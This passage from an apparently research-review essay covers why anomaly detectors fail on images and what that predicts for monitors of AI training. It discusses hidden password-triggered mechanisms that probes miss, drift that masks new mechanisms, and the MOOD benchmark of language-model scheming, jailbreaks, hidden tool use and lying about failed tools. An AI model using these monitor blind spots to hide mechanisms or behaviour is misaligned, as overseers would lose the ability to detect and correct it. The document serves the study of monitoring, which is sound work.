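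In Li and colleagues' experiments, selecting directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 0.10 on average. For the vision transformers, this removed nearly all the error that the oracle could avoid. The oracle made errors on the harder sets, but its AUROC only estimates the best possible AUROC, because the oracle is a linear classifier and can miss differences that a curved boundary would catch. For example, if unfamiliar features surrounded the familiar ones, a distance could separate them better than the oracle.

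Sometimes a classifier lacks the features needed to separate a new class from the known ones. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the aeroplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 and then tested it on dogs. The network classified the three known classes with 95% accuracy, but its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537. Training did not require the network to learn features that distinguish cats from dogs, because it could tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks without them.

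Scores based on logits can fail for the same reason. A small network trained on cars and trucks labelled many dogs as trucks, with about the same confidence as for real trucks.

### Feature selection does not transfer

The best directions depend on the unfamiliar images, and choosing them requires examples of those images. For one of the vision transformers, the top 32 directions for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of that dataset but worsened detection of textures and of iNaturalist's plants and animals. Methods for finding the relevant directions from familiar data alone had little success. For the vision transformers, ViM and relative Mahalanobis, which subtracts a distance to the training data as a whole, improved little or not at all on the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

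Adding an "unknown" class to training has a similar limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unknown class. The network recognised bottles and cans as unknown, but often failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than they resemble cups.

Larger networks with broader training learn more of the relevant features, though slowly. Li and colleagues compared 12 networks, the largest being the vision transformer DINOv2 ViT-G/14, trained on a vast collection of internet images. Even with its features, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was below 0.95. The best of six ordinary detectors did worse, and selecting directions closed much of the gap. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of familiar images, a detector using the largest logit missed 85% of the new-class images with a ResNet-18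 and 45% with the large transformer.

Larger training sets also make it harder to say which classes are new to a network. In a comparison of 54 networks, Li and colleagues found that the softmax score's AUROC rose almost linearly with accuracy up to about 75%, but varied more above that. Some of the best networks had trained on ImageNet-21K, the source of ImageNet-OOD, before their final training on the 1,000 known classes. Their AUROC was much higher than that of other networks with similar accuracy.

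### One architecture, 56 training recipes

Networks of different designs and sizes may differ in accuracy, and in how well detectors work on them, for reasons unrelated to how they were trained. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, therefore kept the architecture and the dataset fixed. They collected 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different recipes and ran 21 detectors on each. Their eight test sets ranged from images of classes similar to ImageNet's to handwritten digits and artificial patterns.

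The supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors* gives each network's average AUROC over all the detectors and test sets. The table shows seven of the 56 networks.

| Training recipe | Accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Strong adversarial training | 54.55% | 0.706 |
| Original ResNet-50 recipe | 76.19% | 0.891 |
| AugMix | 77.63% | 0.897 |
| CutMix | 78.62% | 0.797 |
| timm A1 | 80.14% | 0.847 |
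| timm A1h | 80.15% | 0.757 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92% | 0.743 |

Adversarial training trains the network on images altered to fool it. AugMix blends several altered copies of an image, while CutMix pastes part of one image into another and mixes their labels. The last three recipes come from software libraries and combine several techniques to raise accuracy.

AUROC rose with accuracy up to the original recipe's accuracy and then tended to fall. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 below that point, −0.08 above it, and 0.04 over the whole range. The most accurate of the 56 networks had the second-lowest AUROC. Two networks with nearly the same accuracy, timm A1 and A1h, differed by 0.09 in AUROC.

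These results limit how far Vaze and colleagues' conclusion extends. A weak classifier is usually a poor detector, and making it more accurate usually improves detection. But once a network is reasonably accurate, a training recipe that raises its accuracy further can make detection worse.

One possible reason is the size and spread of the activations, which many detectors use. Krumpl and colleagues examined networks trained with MixUp (which blends whole images and their labels), CutMix, and TorchVision 2, which combines both with label smoothing and other techniques. All three were more accurate than the original network, but their features were more compressed and their largest logits covered a narrower range, so familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped more. However, Vaze and colleagues had improved detection on TinyImageNet by adding label smoothing and warm-up, so a technique may help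 in one training recipe and not in another.

### Matching the detector to the network

Krumpl and colleagues divided the variation in AUROC among its possible sources. The kind of unfamiliar image explained 34%, the choice of network 10%, and the choice of detector 7%. The particular combination of network and detector explained another 21%, and this share rose to about a third when they left out the test sets most similar to ImageNet, on which nearly all detectors struggled. A detector's average score is therefore a rather poor predictor of how it will perform on a particular network.

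Several leading detectors depend on properties of the original ResNet-50. ReAct, for example, limits unusually large activations, and SCALE adjusts the activations before computing an energy score. Both performed best or nearly best on the original network, which researchers commonly use to develop and compare detectors. SCALE still had the best average rank over the 56 networks, but its performance varied widely.

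GRAM, a 2020 method that checks correlations between features in many layers, ranked second and was much steadier. On the other networks, it performed on average less than 2% below its result on the original one. For networks with unusual training, Krumpl and colleagues recommend using methods based on distances or feature statistics, or else testing each combination separately.

They also checked whether detectors only pick out images that the classifier finds difficult. The softmax score had an average AUROC of 0.91 for separating unfamiliar images from correctly classified familiar ones, but only 0.68 when the familiar images were misclassified. For GRAM, both figures were 0.90. GRAM was no better than chance at telling correctly classified images from misclassified ones, so it must have detected the unfamiliar images by something other than difficulty. Since the test sets included digits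 and artificial patterns, it may have been something other than the images' content.

### What the correlations leave open

Krumpl and colleagues compared existing networks, so they can't show which part of a training recipe caused a change in detection. The recipes differ in their image alterations, loss functions and length of training, often all at once. Most recipes also have only one network, so their effect can't be separated from that of the random starting weights. Isolating a cause would require changing one part of the recipe at a time and training several networks for each version. Dietterich and Guyer came closer to this in their experiment with 80 extra classes, because they deliberately changed the training classes and repeated the comparison with five random choices of classes.

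The fall in AUROC at high accuracy is also less regular than the averages suggest. The correlation of −0.08 is very weak, and it is statistically significant only because the analysis pools thousands of combinations of networks, detectors and test sets, many of which share a network. The fall was steep for SCALE and ReAct, negligible for GRAM and absent for one of the softmax-based methods. The results may be somewhat too high for detectors with adjustable settings, because Krumpl and colleagues tuned those settings on a validation set that included unfamiliar images.

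A small additional test on vision transformers gave similar results, but the detailed evidence comes from finished networks of one architecture. Two training recipes can produce very different activations by the end, and the comparison doesn't show how much a detector's scores would change between successive checkpoints of a single run.

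## What the image results predict for a training monitor

The image experiments tested detectors that assess a network's inputs. A training monitor assesses changes in the network itself, and none of the experiments included one. Any prediction about monitors based on these results is therefore an inference by analogy and could be wrong.

The analogy between image detectors and training monitors is worth taking seriously because both measure something other than what their users want to know. Li and colleagues point out that a feature-based detector should determine whether an input comes from a different distribution, but it only measures whether the input's features are unusual. A monitor's users want to know whether the network has learned a new computation, but they can only measure how far its weights, activations or outputs have moved. The failures on images suggest five predictions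 about when such measurements will be misleading, and experiments could refute any of these predictions.

### Large harmless changes will dominate the alarms

Image detectors often flagged cartoons of objects from known classes. Harmless drift is the training monitor's equivalent of the cartoon, and there is a great deal of it. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021), in *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, resumed the training of five image classifiers whose performance had already converged. The weights kept moving at a nearly constant speed, and their distance from the starting point kept growing:

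‖θₖ − θ₀‖² ∝ kᶜ

Here θ₀ stands for the weights when training resumed, θₖ for the weights k steps later, and c for a constant fitted to each network. If this growth continues, the distance a monitor measures from one old checkpoint will eventually exceed any fixed threshold, even if nothing new has formed.

A hypothetical example shows how drift can also hide a mechanism. Suppose harmless drift moves a network by 10 units between two checkpoints, and a new mechanism moves it by 1 unit in an independent direction, at right angles to the drift. The total change is

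√(10² + 1²) = 10.05

The mechanism adds only 0.5% to the total. If drift normally varies between 9 and 11 units, nobody will notice.

The Mahalanobis distance scales each direction by its usual variation, so it would make the mechanism stand out if drift hardly varied along the mechanism's direction. But the monitor has to estimate that variation from earlier checkpoints. With 200 checkpoints of a network with a billion weights, the estimated covariance covers at most 199 independent directions, and the mechanism may well lie outside the space they span.

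### A new mechanism may register as no change or as a simplification

A classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs almost the same features as cats, so a distance-based detector missed the dogs. New mechanisms can be just as hard to detect. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to compute two properties of its input, one easy (linear) and one hard (highly nonlinear). The network computed both perfectly on new data, but the easy property explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one only about 5%.

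Lampinen and colleagues then compared which inputs different networks represented as similar. A network that computed both properties looked very much like one that computed only the easy property. A monitor that used this method to compare a network before and after it learned the hard property might therefore find almost no change.

Generative models made a different mistake when they scored images of house numbers as more familiar than their own training photographs, largely because house numbers are simpler. A monitor built on the assumption that new mechanisms always make a network more complex could make a similar mistake. A network that replaces many memorised answers with one general rule may become simpler. Researchers in developmental interpretability have seen something like this as induction heads form. The model's estimated complexity fell at an early stage, when heads that attend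 to the previous token began to appear.

A fall in complexity is also hard to interpret. *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation* (Karlov and Kravatskiy, 2026) estimates complexity from a single quantity logged during training, such as the overall size of the weights. The estimate is roughly how many independent variables are needed to describe the way that quantity varies. It fell both when most of a classifier's layers were frozen and when half of its weights were removed, even though freezing concentrated the weight updates in fewer directions and removing weights spread them over more.

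### Results will depend on what the monitor measures

Le Lan and Dinh showed that a change of coordinates can reorder density scores. Neural networks have a similar freedom in how their weights are scaled. A ReLU neuron outputs its input if that is positive, and zero otherwise. If we multiply all the weights leading into such a neuron, and any bias, by 10 and divide all the weights leading out of it by 10, its activation becomes ten times larger but the network's outputs stay exactly the same. A monitor would therefore report a large change if it measured the weights or that neuron's activation, and none if it measured the outputs.

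The choice of layer matters too. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) measured how well each layer of an image classifier detected unfamiliar inputs. Early layers, which respond to edges and other simple patterns, seemed good candidates for detecting corrupted versions of familiar images. A monitor that reads early layers may therefore react mostly to surface changes.

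Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, give an idea of how large such differences can be. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, to fine-tune four language models on narrow datasets, such as risky financial advice. Some of these datasets also made the models give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They then tested how well monitors fitted to labelled examples could identify the dangerous checkpoints in new runs. A monitor based on the total size of the weight change missed 50% of them, one based on training loss missed 47%, and one based on the size of the average activation change missed 24%. Recording the weight change layer by layer reduced the misses from 50% to 17%. False positive rates ranged from 2% to 17%, so the comparison is only approximate.

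### Probe inputs that never trigger a mechanism will miss it

Photographs of dogs and vehicles could not show whether a classifier had learned "dog" or "animal". A monitor that compares activations or outputs has the same problem, because it has to run each checkpoint on a set of probe inputs. If a network learns to respond to a password, its activations and outputs may be almost unchanged on probes that don't contain the password.

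If a mechanism responds to a share p of inputs, the chance that n random probes all fail to trigger it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A set of 1,000 probes has a 90% chance of missing a mechanism that responds to one input in 10,000. Averaging the activations over all the probes makes a miss more likely, because a single probe that triggers the mechanism contributes only a thousandth of the average.

Mechanisms that respond to common inputs are much easier to trigger. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) split the weight changes of two small language models into separate directions. Movement along a typical direction improved the models' predictions for about half the tokens they examined, so almost any set of probes would include some of those tokens. The prediction from the image results therefore matters mainly for mechanisms with rare triggers.

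### A detector's calibration will drift as the network trains

Krumpl and colleagues found that, across finished networks, detection improved with accuracy up to a point and then tended to get worse. Detection also changes within a single run. In *Average of Pruning* (2023), Cheng, Zhu and colleagues measured how well an image classifier separated familiar from unfamiliar images during training. The AUROC first rose, then fell while the test error was still improving. Near the end of training, the AUROC swung sharply between neighbouring checkpoints, while the test error was much steadier. Even a small random change to the final weights could alter the AUROC considerably.

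*Unleashing Mask* (2023) reports that checkpoints from the middle of training can detect unfamiliar images better than the final network. *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (2022) found that fine-tuning text classifiers for longer made detection worse for nearly every combination of model and method. The classifiers had converged after 3,000 steps and showed no overfitting even after 20,000, so the decline in detection did not show up in the validation loss.

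A threshold can also become wrong while the ranking stays good. Nghiem and colleagues applied their best monitor, calibrated on LoRA runs, to runs that fine-tuned all of a model's weights. The AUROC was still above 0.9, but the share of dangerous checkpoints it missed rose from about 2% to 22%. The activations had drifted gradually over about 60 steps in the LoRA runs, but in the new runs the drift levelled off within ten.

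### How many alarms would be real

Even a monitor with stable calibration could produce mostly false alarms, because dangerous changes are presumably rare. As a second hypothetical example, take a monitor that catches 90% of targets and has a false positive rate of 5%. It makes 1,000 comparisons between checkpoints, and two of them contain a target:

True alarms: 2 × 0.90 = 1.8
False alarms: 998 × 0.05 ≈ 50

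Only about one alarm in 29 is real. The false positive rate would have to fall to 0.18% for false alarms to be no more common than true ones. Whether 50 false alarms are too many depends on how much work it takes to investigate one. They would hardly matter if an automatic test could resolve each in an hour, but they would make the monitor useless if each took interpretability researchers a month of work.

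Even a low false-alarm rate can also produce many false alarms over a long run. Karlov and Kravatskiy used the loss history of a small transformer to predict spikes in its loss. Their method gave advance warning of 22 of 23 spikes, with 2.44 false alarms per 10,000 updates. At that rate, a run of a million updates would produce 244 false alarms, even though the researchers had specified in advance what kind of event to look for.

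### Where the analogy breaks down

One advantage a training monitor has over an image detector is that checkpoints come in order, while an image detector usually judges each picture separately. Averaging neighbouring checkpoints may make a useful mechanism easier to see, because the mechanism should persist while random movement partly cancels. Cheng and colleagues found that averaging a classifier's weights over the later part of training made its AUROC much more stable.

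The monitor's users also have the complete network. They can copy some of the new weights into the old checkpoint and see which behaviour changes, or look for a mechanism in the weights even if no probe triggers it. They know which data the network had just been trained on, and can retrain without a suspicious batch.

Repeated runs could reduce false alarms a great deal. In the hypothetical example above, suppose developers run the training twice and investigate only when both runs raise an alarm at the same comparison. If errors in the two runs are independent and both targets form at the same time in each, the expected numbers are:

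True alarms: 2 × 0.90² = 1.6
False alarms: 998 × 0.05² ≈ 2.5

These assumptions are optimistic. A planned drop in the learning rate would disturb both runs at the same step, so some false alarms would appear in both. A mechanism might also form at different times in the two runs, or in only one of them. Training a large model twice is expensive, so comparing two runs is more practical for small models and fine-tuning.

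The main difficulty for a training monitor is the lack of a fixed normal state. An image detector can learn what is familiar from thousands of photographs that do not change, but a model changes from each checkpoint to the next, and an amount of change that is normal early in training may be abnormal later. A monitor can't simply use one checkpoint as a permanent reference, because the model keeps drifting away from it. Comparing only neighbouring checkpoints avoids this growing distance, but a mechanism that forms over 100 comparisons may then add only a hundredth of its effect to each.

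The impossibility theorems for image detectors do not carry over directly to a training monitor, because they concern whether a detector can distinguish two distributions, and checkpoints with different weights are obviously different. The difficulty is deciding whether the difference matters, which still requires some assumption about what matters.

### Sudden transitions

A monitor would have less to do if it only had to look for sudden transitions. John Wentworth argued for concentrating on them on the grounds that slow changes give people time to see where a network is heading. Supporters of developmental interpretability accept that some dangerous abilities may form gradually, but consider the sudden ones more dangerous because nobody can anticipate them.

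Daniel Murfet, a co-author of the post by Hoogland and colleagues, adds in the comments that training and test performance lag behind transitions. The learning coefficient, a measure of a network's effective complexity from singular learning theory, seemed to reveal a transition sooner in the group's early experiments with small models.

Supporters also doubt that small transitions would overwhelm a monitor. They expect transitions to vary in size. Large ones, such as the formation of induction heads, change how the whole network computes and are fairly easy to find. Small ones are hard to see, so researchers would start with the large ones and move on to smaller ones as their tools improved.

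This answers the worry about false alarms by accepting misses. If small transitions are too faint to raise an alarm, the monitor will also miss a dangerous one of the same size. A monitor sensitive enough to catch it will probably flag the harmless ones too. Supporters acknowledge that the transitions relevant to alignment might all be small.

There could be a great many of them. Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a small transformer to add three-digit numbers, and divided the change in each token's loss among directions in weight space. To a first approximation, the contribution of direction b is

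⟨b, ∇L(x; θₜ)⟩ × ⟨b, θₜ₊₁ − θₜ⟩

This is the slope of the loss along b, multiplied by how far the weights moved along b. The researchers added a correction for curvature, then grouped tokens whose losses changed in similar ways. They called a change a hidden breakthrough if it came after step 1,000, when the average loss had flattened.

When the researchers grouped tokens by their ordinary loss, no group had a hidden breakthrough, but 35.5% of groups did when they used the separate directions. One of these groups consisted almost entirely of tokens that required carrying a digit, a skill that the ordinary loss curves had not isolated. The researchers found similar hidden changes for grammatical constructions in a model trained on Wikipedia.

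These results don't show that every hidden change was abrupt, because the method dates a breakthrough to the point where a curve accelerates most, and even a gradual curve has such a point. The largest model also had only 40 million parameters. Still, *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) also found that a smooth loss curve can hide several transitions. Breakthroughs in one of its language models seemed to happen all at once, but the checkpoints may have been too far apart to separate them.

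The argument that slow changes are safer holds only if people are measuring the right thing, because otherwise they can't extrapolate the change. If nobody has specified the danger, a harmful mechanism could grow slowly throughout training without anyone noticing.

### Controls that would test the predictions

To test the predictions, researchers need training runs with known changes. They could plant mechanisms such as a response to a password, varying their size and when they are planted, and compare them with harmless changes. The table lists a suitable test for each prediction and a result that would count against it.

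| Prediction | Test | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless changes dominate the alarms | Compare planted mechanisms with harmless retraining that moves the network at least as far | The mechanisms still get higher scores |
| A new mechanism looks like no change or a simplification | Plant mechanisms of several kinds and sizes | Measured change and complexity rise reliably each time |
| Results depend on what the monitor measures | Measure the same changes in weights, activations and outputs | All three rank the changes in much the same order |
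| Untriggered mechanisms go unnoticed | Plant a rare trigger and use probes with and without it | Detection is equally good without the trigger |
| Calibration drifts | Plant the same mechanism early, midway and late | One threshold gives similar error rates throughout |

All these tests should include untrained networks, because finding a feature in a checkpoint doesn't show that training put it there. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into candidate features, to trained language models and to models with random weights. In many settings, features from both got similar interpretability scores. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), the study behind the experiment with easy and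 hard properties, a linear classifier could read the easy property from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy.

A monitor should be tested on harmless retraining that matches the dangerous kind as closely as possible. Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned models on the same questions about extreme sports, with either dangerous or harmless answers. For one model, harmless training produced 72% as much drift as dangerous training, yet almost no misaligned answers. Their best monitor flagged 0.9% of safe checkpoints in this experiment and missed 6.2% of dangerous ones. A stricter test would continue the harmless training until it caused as much drift as the dangerous training.

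Researchers should also vary the step at which they change training. When Karlov and Kravatskiy altered training at a fixed step, their complexity measure detected all but one of the strong interventions without false alarms. When they varied the step, it missed some and raised alarms in unchanged runs. A simpler measure, the average change in the size of the weights, detected every intervention in that test without false alarms.

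An oracle ceiling, like those used for image classifiers, would help show whether misses come from the measurements or from the anomaly score. The oracle would be a classifier trained on labelled examples of harmless changes and planted mechanisms. But its success would be weak evidence about dangers that nobody has labelled. When Nghiem and colleagues removed nearly all the strongly dangerous examples from their monitor's calibration data, its miss rate rose to 68%.

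Even a perfect detector of new mechanisms would not catch every danger. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images by telling it which images were unfamiliar. In most of their tests, it still missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because classifiers also make mistakes on familiar images. A network could similarly become dangerous by using existing mechanisms in a new situation, so the planted changes should include some that alter behaviour without adding a mechanism.

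## Trials of anomaly detectors on language models

Most researchers who test anomaly detectors on language models keep the models' weights fixed, so their results apply only indirectly to monitoring training. But the results show whether the failures found with images also occur in the models that people most want to monitor.

### Perplexity as a detector

A language model predicts each token from the ones before it, so it can supply a likelihood for any text. Researchers usually convert this into perplexity:

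PPL(x) = exp( −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) )

T is the number of tokens. A high perplexity counts as a sign that the text is unfamiliar. Averaging over tokens stops long texts from looking unfamiliar just because they are long.

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) compares perplexity with the maximum softmax probability of a text classifier. On news stories about topics absent from training, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.60 and the softmax score had 0.79. Perplexity did better when the task stayed the same and only the source of the text changed. With film reviews as the familiar data and business reviews as the unfamiliar data, perplexity reached 0.99 and the softmax score 0.58. But the classifier labelled both kinds of review with about 94% accuracy, so a user who cares only about new content would consider perplexity's alarms false.

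Repetitive text causes errors in perplexity-based detection, much as plain backgrounds do in image models. When the researchers added the phrase "and true is true" five times to familiar examples, perplexity's AUROC was 0.20. It was 0.05 for pairs of sentences that were nearly identical except for a word and its opposite. A simple classifier trained on word counts, with labelled examples of the unfamiliar text, scored at least 0.97 on both sets. The words alone were therefore enough to identify the unfamiliar text, but perplexity usually ranked it as more familiar than the familiar text.

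Ren, Luo and colleagues found a similar problem with a model that summarises news (*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, 2022). They fine-tuned it on BBC articles and then gave it articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The perplexity of its summaries detected the CNN and Daily Mail articles with an AUROC of 0.42, while the Mahalanobis distance of the activations behind those summaries had an AUROC of 0.94. For a translation model, however, none of the scores they tried, including those based on activations, detected legal texts with an AUROC above 0.51, perhaps because these texts shared more individual words with the training data than any other test set did.

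*Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) replaces raw likelihood with the ratio between a fine-tuned model's likelihood and the original model's, a remedy similar to the background correction for images. Reading other layers may not be enough to catch content errors. According to *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026), previous work found that grammatical errors show up in earlier layers than errors of meaning, and that violations of common sense often don't show up in any intermediate layer.

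### The MOOD benchmark

None of those tests involved a misbehaving model. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) asked whether anomaly detectors could catch kinds of misbehaviour that a safety classifier had never seen. Companies already use such classifiers to flag unsafe conversations. But existing classifiers were trained on vast collections of unsafe conversations, so it is hard to find misbehaviour that is new to them.

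Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own classifiers on 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, from which they excluded seven kinds of misbehaviour. These seven make up the test sets of their benchmark, Misalignment Out Of Distribution (MOOD). A second language model checked samples of the training conversations for the excluded kinds. It flagged few, and most of those flags were wrong.

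They then added an anomaly score to the classifier's score:

S(x) = S_classifier(x) + λ · S_anomaly(x)

The anomaly score was perplexity, the Mahalanobis distance or an average of the two after rescaling. The researchers set λ as high as they could without missing more of the familiar kinds of harm, so they never tuned it on the excluded kinds. The threshold allowed 1% false positives on harmless conversations like those in training. The table shows recall, the share of misbehaviour flagged, for classifiers based on Gemma 2 9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters.

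| Misbehaviour | Classifier alone | With Mahalanobis | With Mahalanobis and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of harm | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about failed or missing tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming (planning harm while avoiding detection) | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
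| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The averages include the familiar kinds of harm. For the seven excluded kinds alone, recall started lower and rose slightly more, from 31.3% to 39.2%.

The benefit varied between models. Adding both scores to a classifier based on Qwen2.5 1.5B raised its average recall from 29.3% to 36.7%, slightly above the 36.0% that a classifier about 20 times larger reached without the scores. With Gemma 2 27B, the same addition raised recall only from 40.4% to 40.8%. An ensemble of five classifiers did no better than a single one, because their scores were highly correlated. Nalisnick and colleagues also found that ensembles of image models did not help.

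### False alarms on Swahili

Feng and colleagues translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili to measure false alarms on unusual text. This is almost purely covariate shift, since only the language changes. The classifier alone flagged none of them. It flagged 10.9% with perplexity added and 98.4% with the Mahalanobis distance added.

At the same threshold, the version using Mahalanobis distance flagged only 1.8% of the insecure code. This matches the image results, in which detectors rated cartoons of known objects as more anomalous than photographs of new ones. It also shares a weakness with the image results, because a change of language is a very large change in appearance. Milder harmless changes, such as slang or an unusual topic, might cause far fewer false alarms.

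MOOD also lacks harmless counterparts to its examples of misbehaviour, such as secure code or honest use of tools, so a detector that flagged all the insecure code might be reacting to code in general. Some of the gain on jailbreaks may come from the prompts' unusual appearance, because several of them hide a request in a cipher. Feng and colleagues checked that the test conversations resembled the training data in length and reading level, but this rules out only the crudest cues.

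### Why tool deception and insecure code escaped

In one of the MOOD conversations, a user asks for a music playlist, the tool returns an error, and the model says the playlist is ready. The lie is a mismatch between the tool's error and the model's reply, so few tokens are surprising and they barely change the average log-probability. If ten tokens out of 300 each had a log-probability four nats lower than usual, the average would fall by only 0.13 nats, which is probably less than the normal variation between harmless conversations. Sycophancy is easier to detect because flattering words appear throughout the answer.

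The Mahalanobis distance failed for a different reason. Feng and colleagues computed it from the safety classifier's activations at the last token. When they plotted these activations for a larger classifier, familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line from safe to unsafe. Tool deception and insecure code lay further from that line than the other misbehaviour, and the Mahalanobis distance gave its largest relative gains on these two, though from a starting point near zero. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model's representations can collapse distinctions that don't matter in its training data, as happened with cats and dogs in Li and colleagues' image classifier.

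The combined score probably made the problem worse. In the classifier's training data, every tool call succeeded and every conversation with a tool call was labeled "safe". A confident "safe" from the classifier can therefore cancel a moderately high anomaly score.

Recall also depended on which model the activations came from. When Feng and colleagues took them from the original language model instead of the safety classifier, average recall fell from 44.8% to 39.4%, hardly better than with no anomaly score.

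### Adding harmless anomalies to the reference data

Feng and colleagues accept that anomaly detectors raise false alarms, but argue that developers can check the anomalies and add the harmless ones to the reference data. Adding 20 Swahili conversations cut the false positive rate on Swahili from 98.4% to 7.6%, and average recall stayed at 44.8%.

A hypothetical example shows how so few conversations can have such a large effect. Suppose 10,000 reference conversations have a standard deviation of 1 along some direction, and Swahili conversations lie 100 units away along it. The squared distance of the Swahili conversations is then about 10,000. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the reference data raises the variance along that direction from 1 to about 21, which reduces their squared distance to below 500.

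The larger variance applies to everything that differs in the same direction, so a harmful conversation in Swahili would also look much less anomalous. MOOD contains no such conversations, so the unchanged recall doesn't measure this risk. The classifier might still catch them, but only if it can detect that kind of harm in Swahili.

Adding harmless anomalies to the reference data should work when they fall into a few recurring kinds, someone can confirm that they are harmless, and dangerous cases differ from the reference data in some other way. Text in another language easily meets the first two conditions. Changes in a network during training may not, because drift can keep moving in new directions and nobody can check a weight change by reading it. If developers added a dangerous change to the reference data by mistake, the monitor would become less likely to flag it again.

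Labelled examples of other dangers sometimes helped more than an anomaly score. Feng and colleagues trained classifiers on the original data plus six of the seven excluded kinds of misbehaviour, then tested them on the seventh. Recall rose from 37.1% to 81.6% for scheming and from 2.8% to 40.7% for hidden use of tools, although the second gain came partly from training on a similar set of lies about tools. For insecure code, recall reached only 1.9%, so more varied training data can't be relied on to cover a new kind of danger either.

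### Mechanistic anomaly detection

A model can also give an ordinary answer to an ordinary question for a bad reason. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2022, tries to flag outputs that come from an unusual internal process. The detector learns what normal processing looks like from a set of trusted examples and needs no description of abnormal processing. A training monitor has a similar task, but this detector evaluates one answer at a time from a finished model.

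Testing the idea requires a model with two known ways of producing answers. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contained Bob. In the addition task, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the sum, so the model should accept 12 + 14 = 26 for Alice and 12 + 14 = 36 for Bob. In another task, Bob's rule counts a review as positive if it contains any word from a list of positive words.

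Mallen and colleagues fitted a detector to Alice's easy questions only, then tested whether it could separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's. The best versions averaged an AUROC of 0.95. But every trusted prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob", so a detector could succeed by reacting to the name, not to how the model reached its answer.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) replaced the two names with 16 that call for correct answers and 16 that call for the faulty rule. The trusted examples used four names from the first group, and the test questions used only names that the detector had not seen. For a detector using the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral 7B's activations, this change made detection harder, or at least no easier, in every task but one. The AUROC fell substantially in many tasks,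 which suggests that the earlier detectors had relied heavily on the names.

The table shows the AUROC for each task with the new names, averaged over the detectors that Johnston and colleagues tried.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
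| Population of a city | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Whether one sentence implies or contradicts another | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Sentiment of a review | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 |

Detection worked well for arithmetic and unevenly for the other tasks. Llama never properly learned the faulty rule for hemispheres, sentence pairs or science questions, so some of its low scores are not failures of the detectors. In the population and science tasks, nearly all the easy questions had the answer "true" and nearly all the hard ones "false", so even correct answers to hard questions could look anomalous. The detectors failed most clearly on sentiment, where most did little better than chance even though the models had learned to behave differently for the two groups of names.

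Mistral barely learned to treat the two groups of names differently in the modular addition task, yet detectors separated the groups with an average AUROC of 0.88, so they must have picked up something other than a change in behaviour. Varying the names may not fully remove this shortcut, because a model that follows a different rule for each group has to represent which group a name belongs to. A detector could use that representation without detecting the faulty rule.

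Trying more detectors did not help much. Johnston and colleagues compared the Mahalanobis distance with a method based on neighbouring examples and with a count of features that had never been active on trusted data. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of these two methods correlated with those of the Mahalanobis distance at 0.97 and 0.99. Detectors that estimated how much each part of the network affected the answer had a lower correlation, 0.60, but they performed worse on average, and simply combining them with activations did not improve results. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful where the stakes are low.

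### Functional attribution

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid activations altogether. They make many small random changes to a model's weights and record how its loss on each example changes. If two examples depend on the same mechanism, damage to that mechanism should raise the loss on both. The score for a new input x is its average correlation with the trusted examples zᵢ:

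A(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ corr_w [ loss(zᵢ; w), loss(x, ŷ; w) ]
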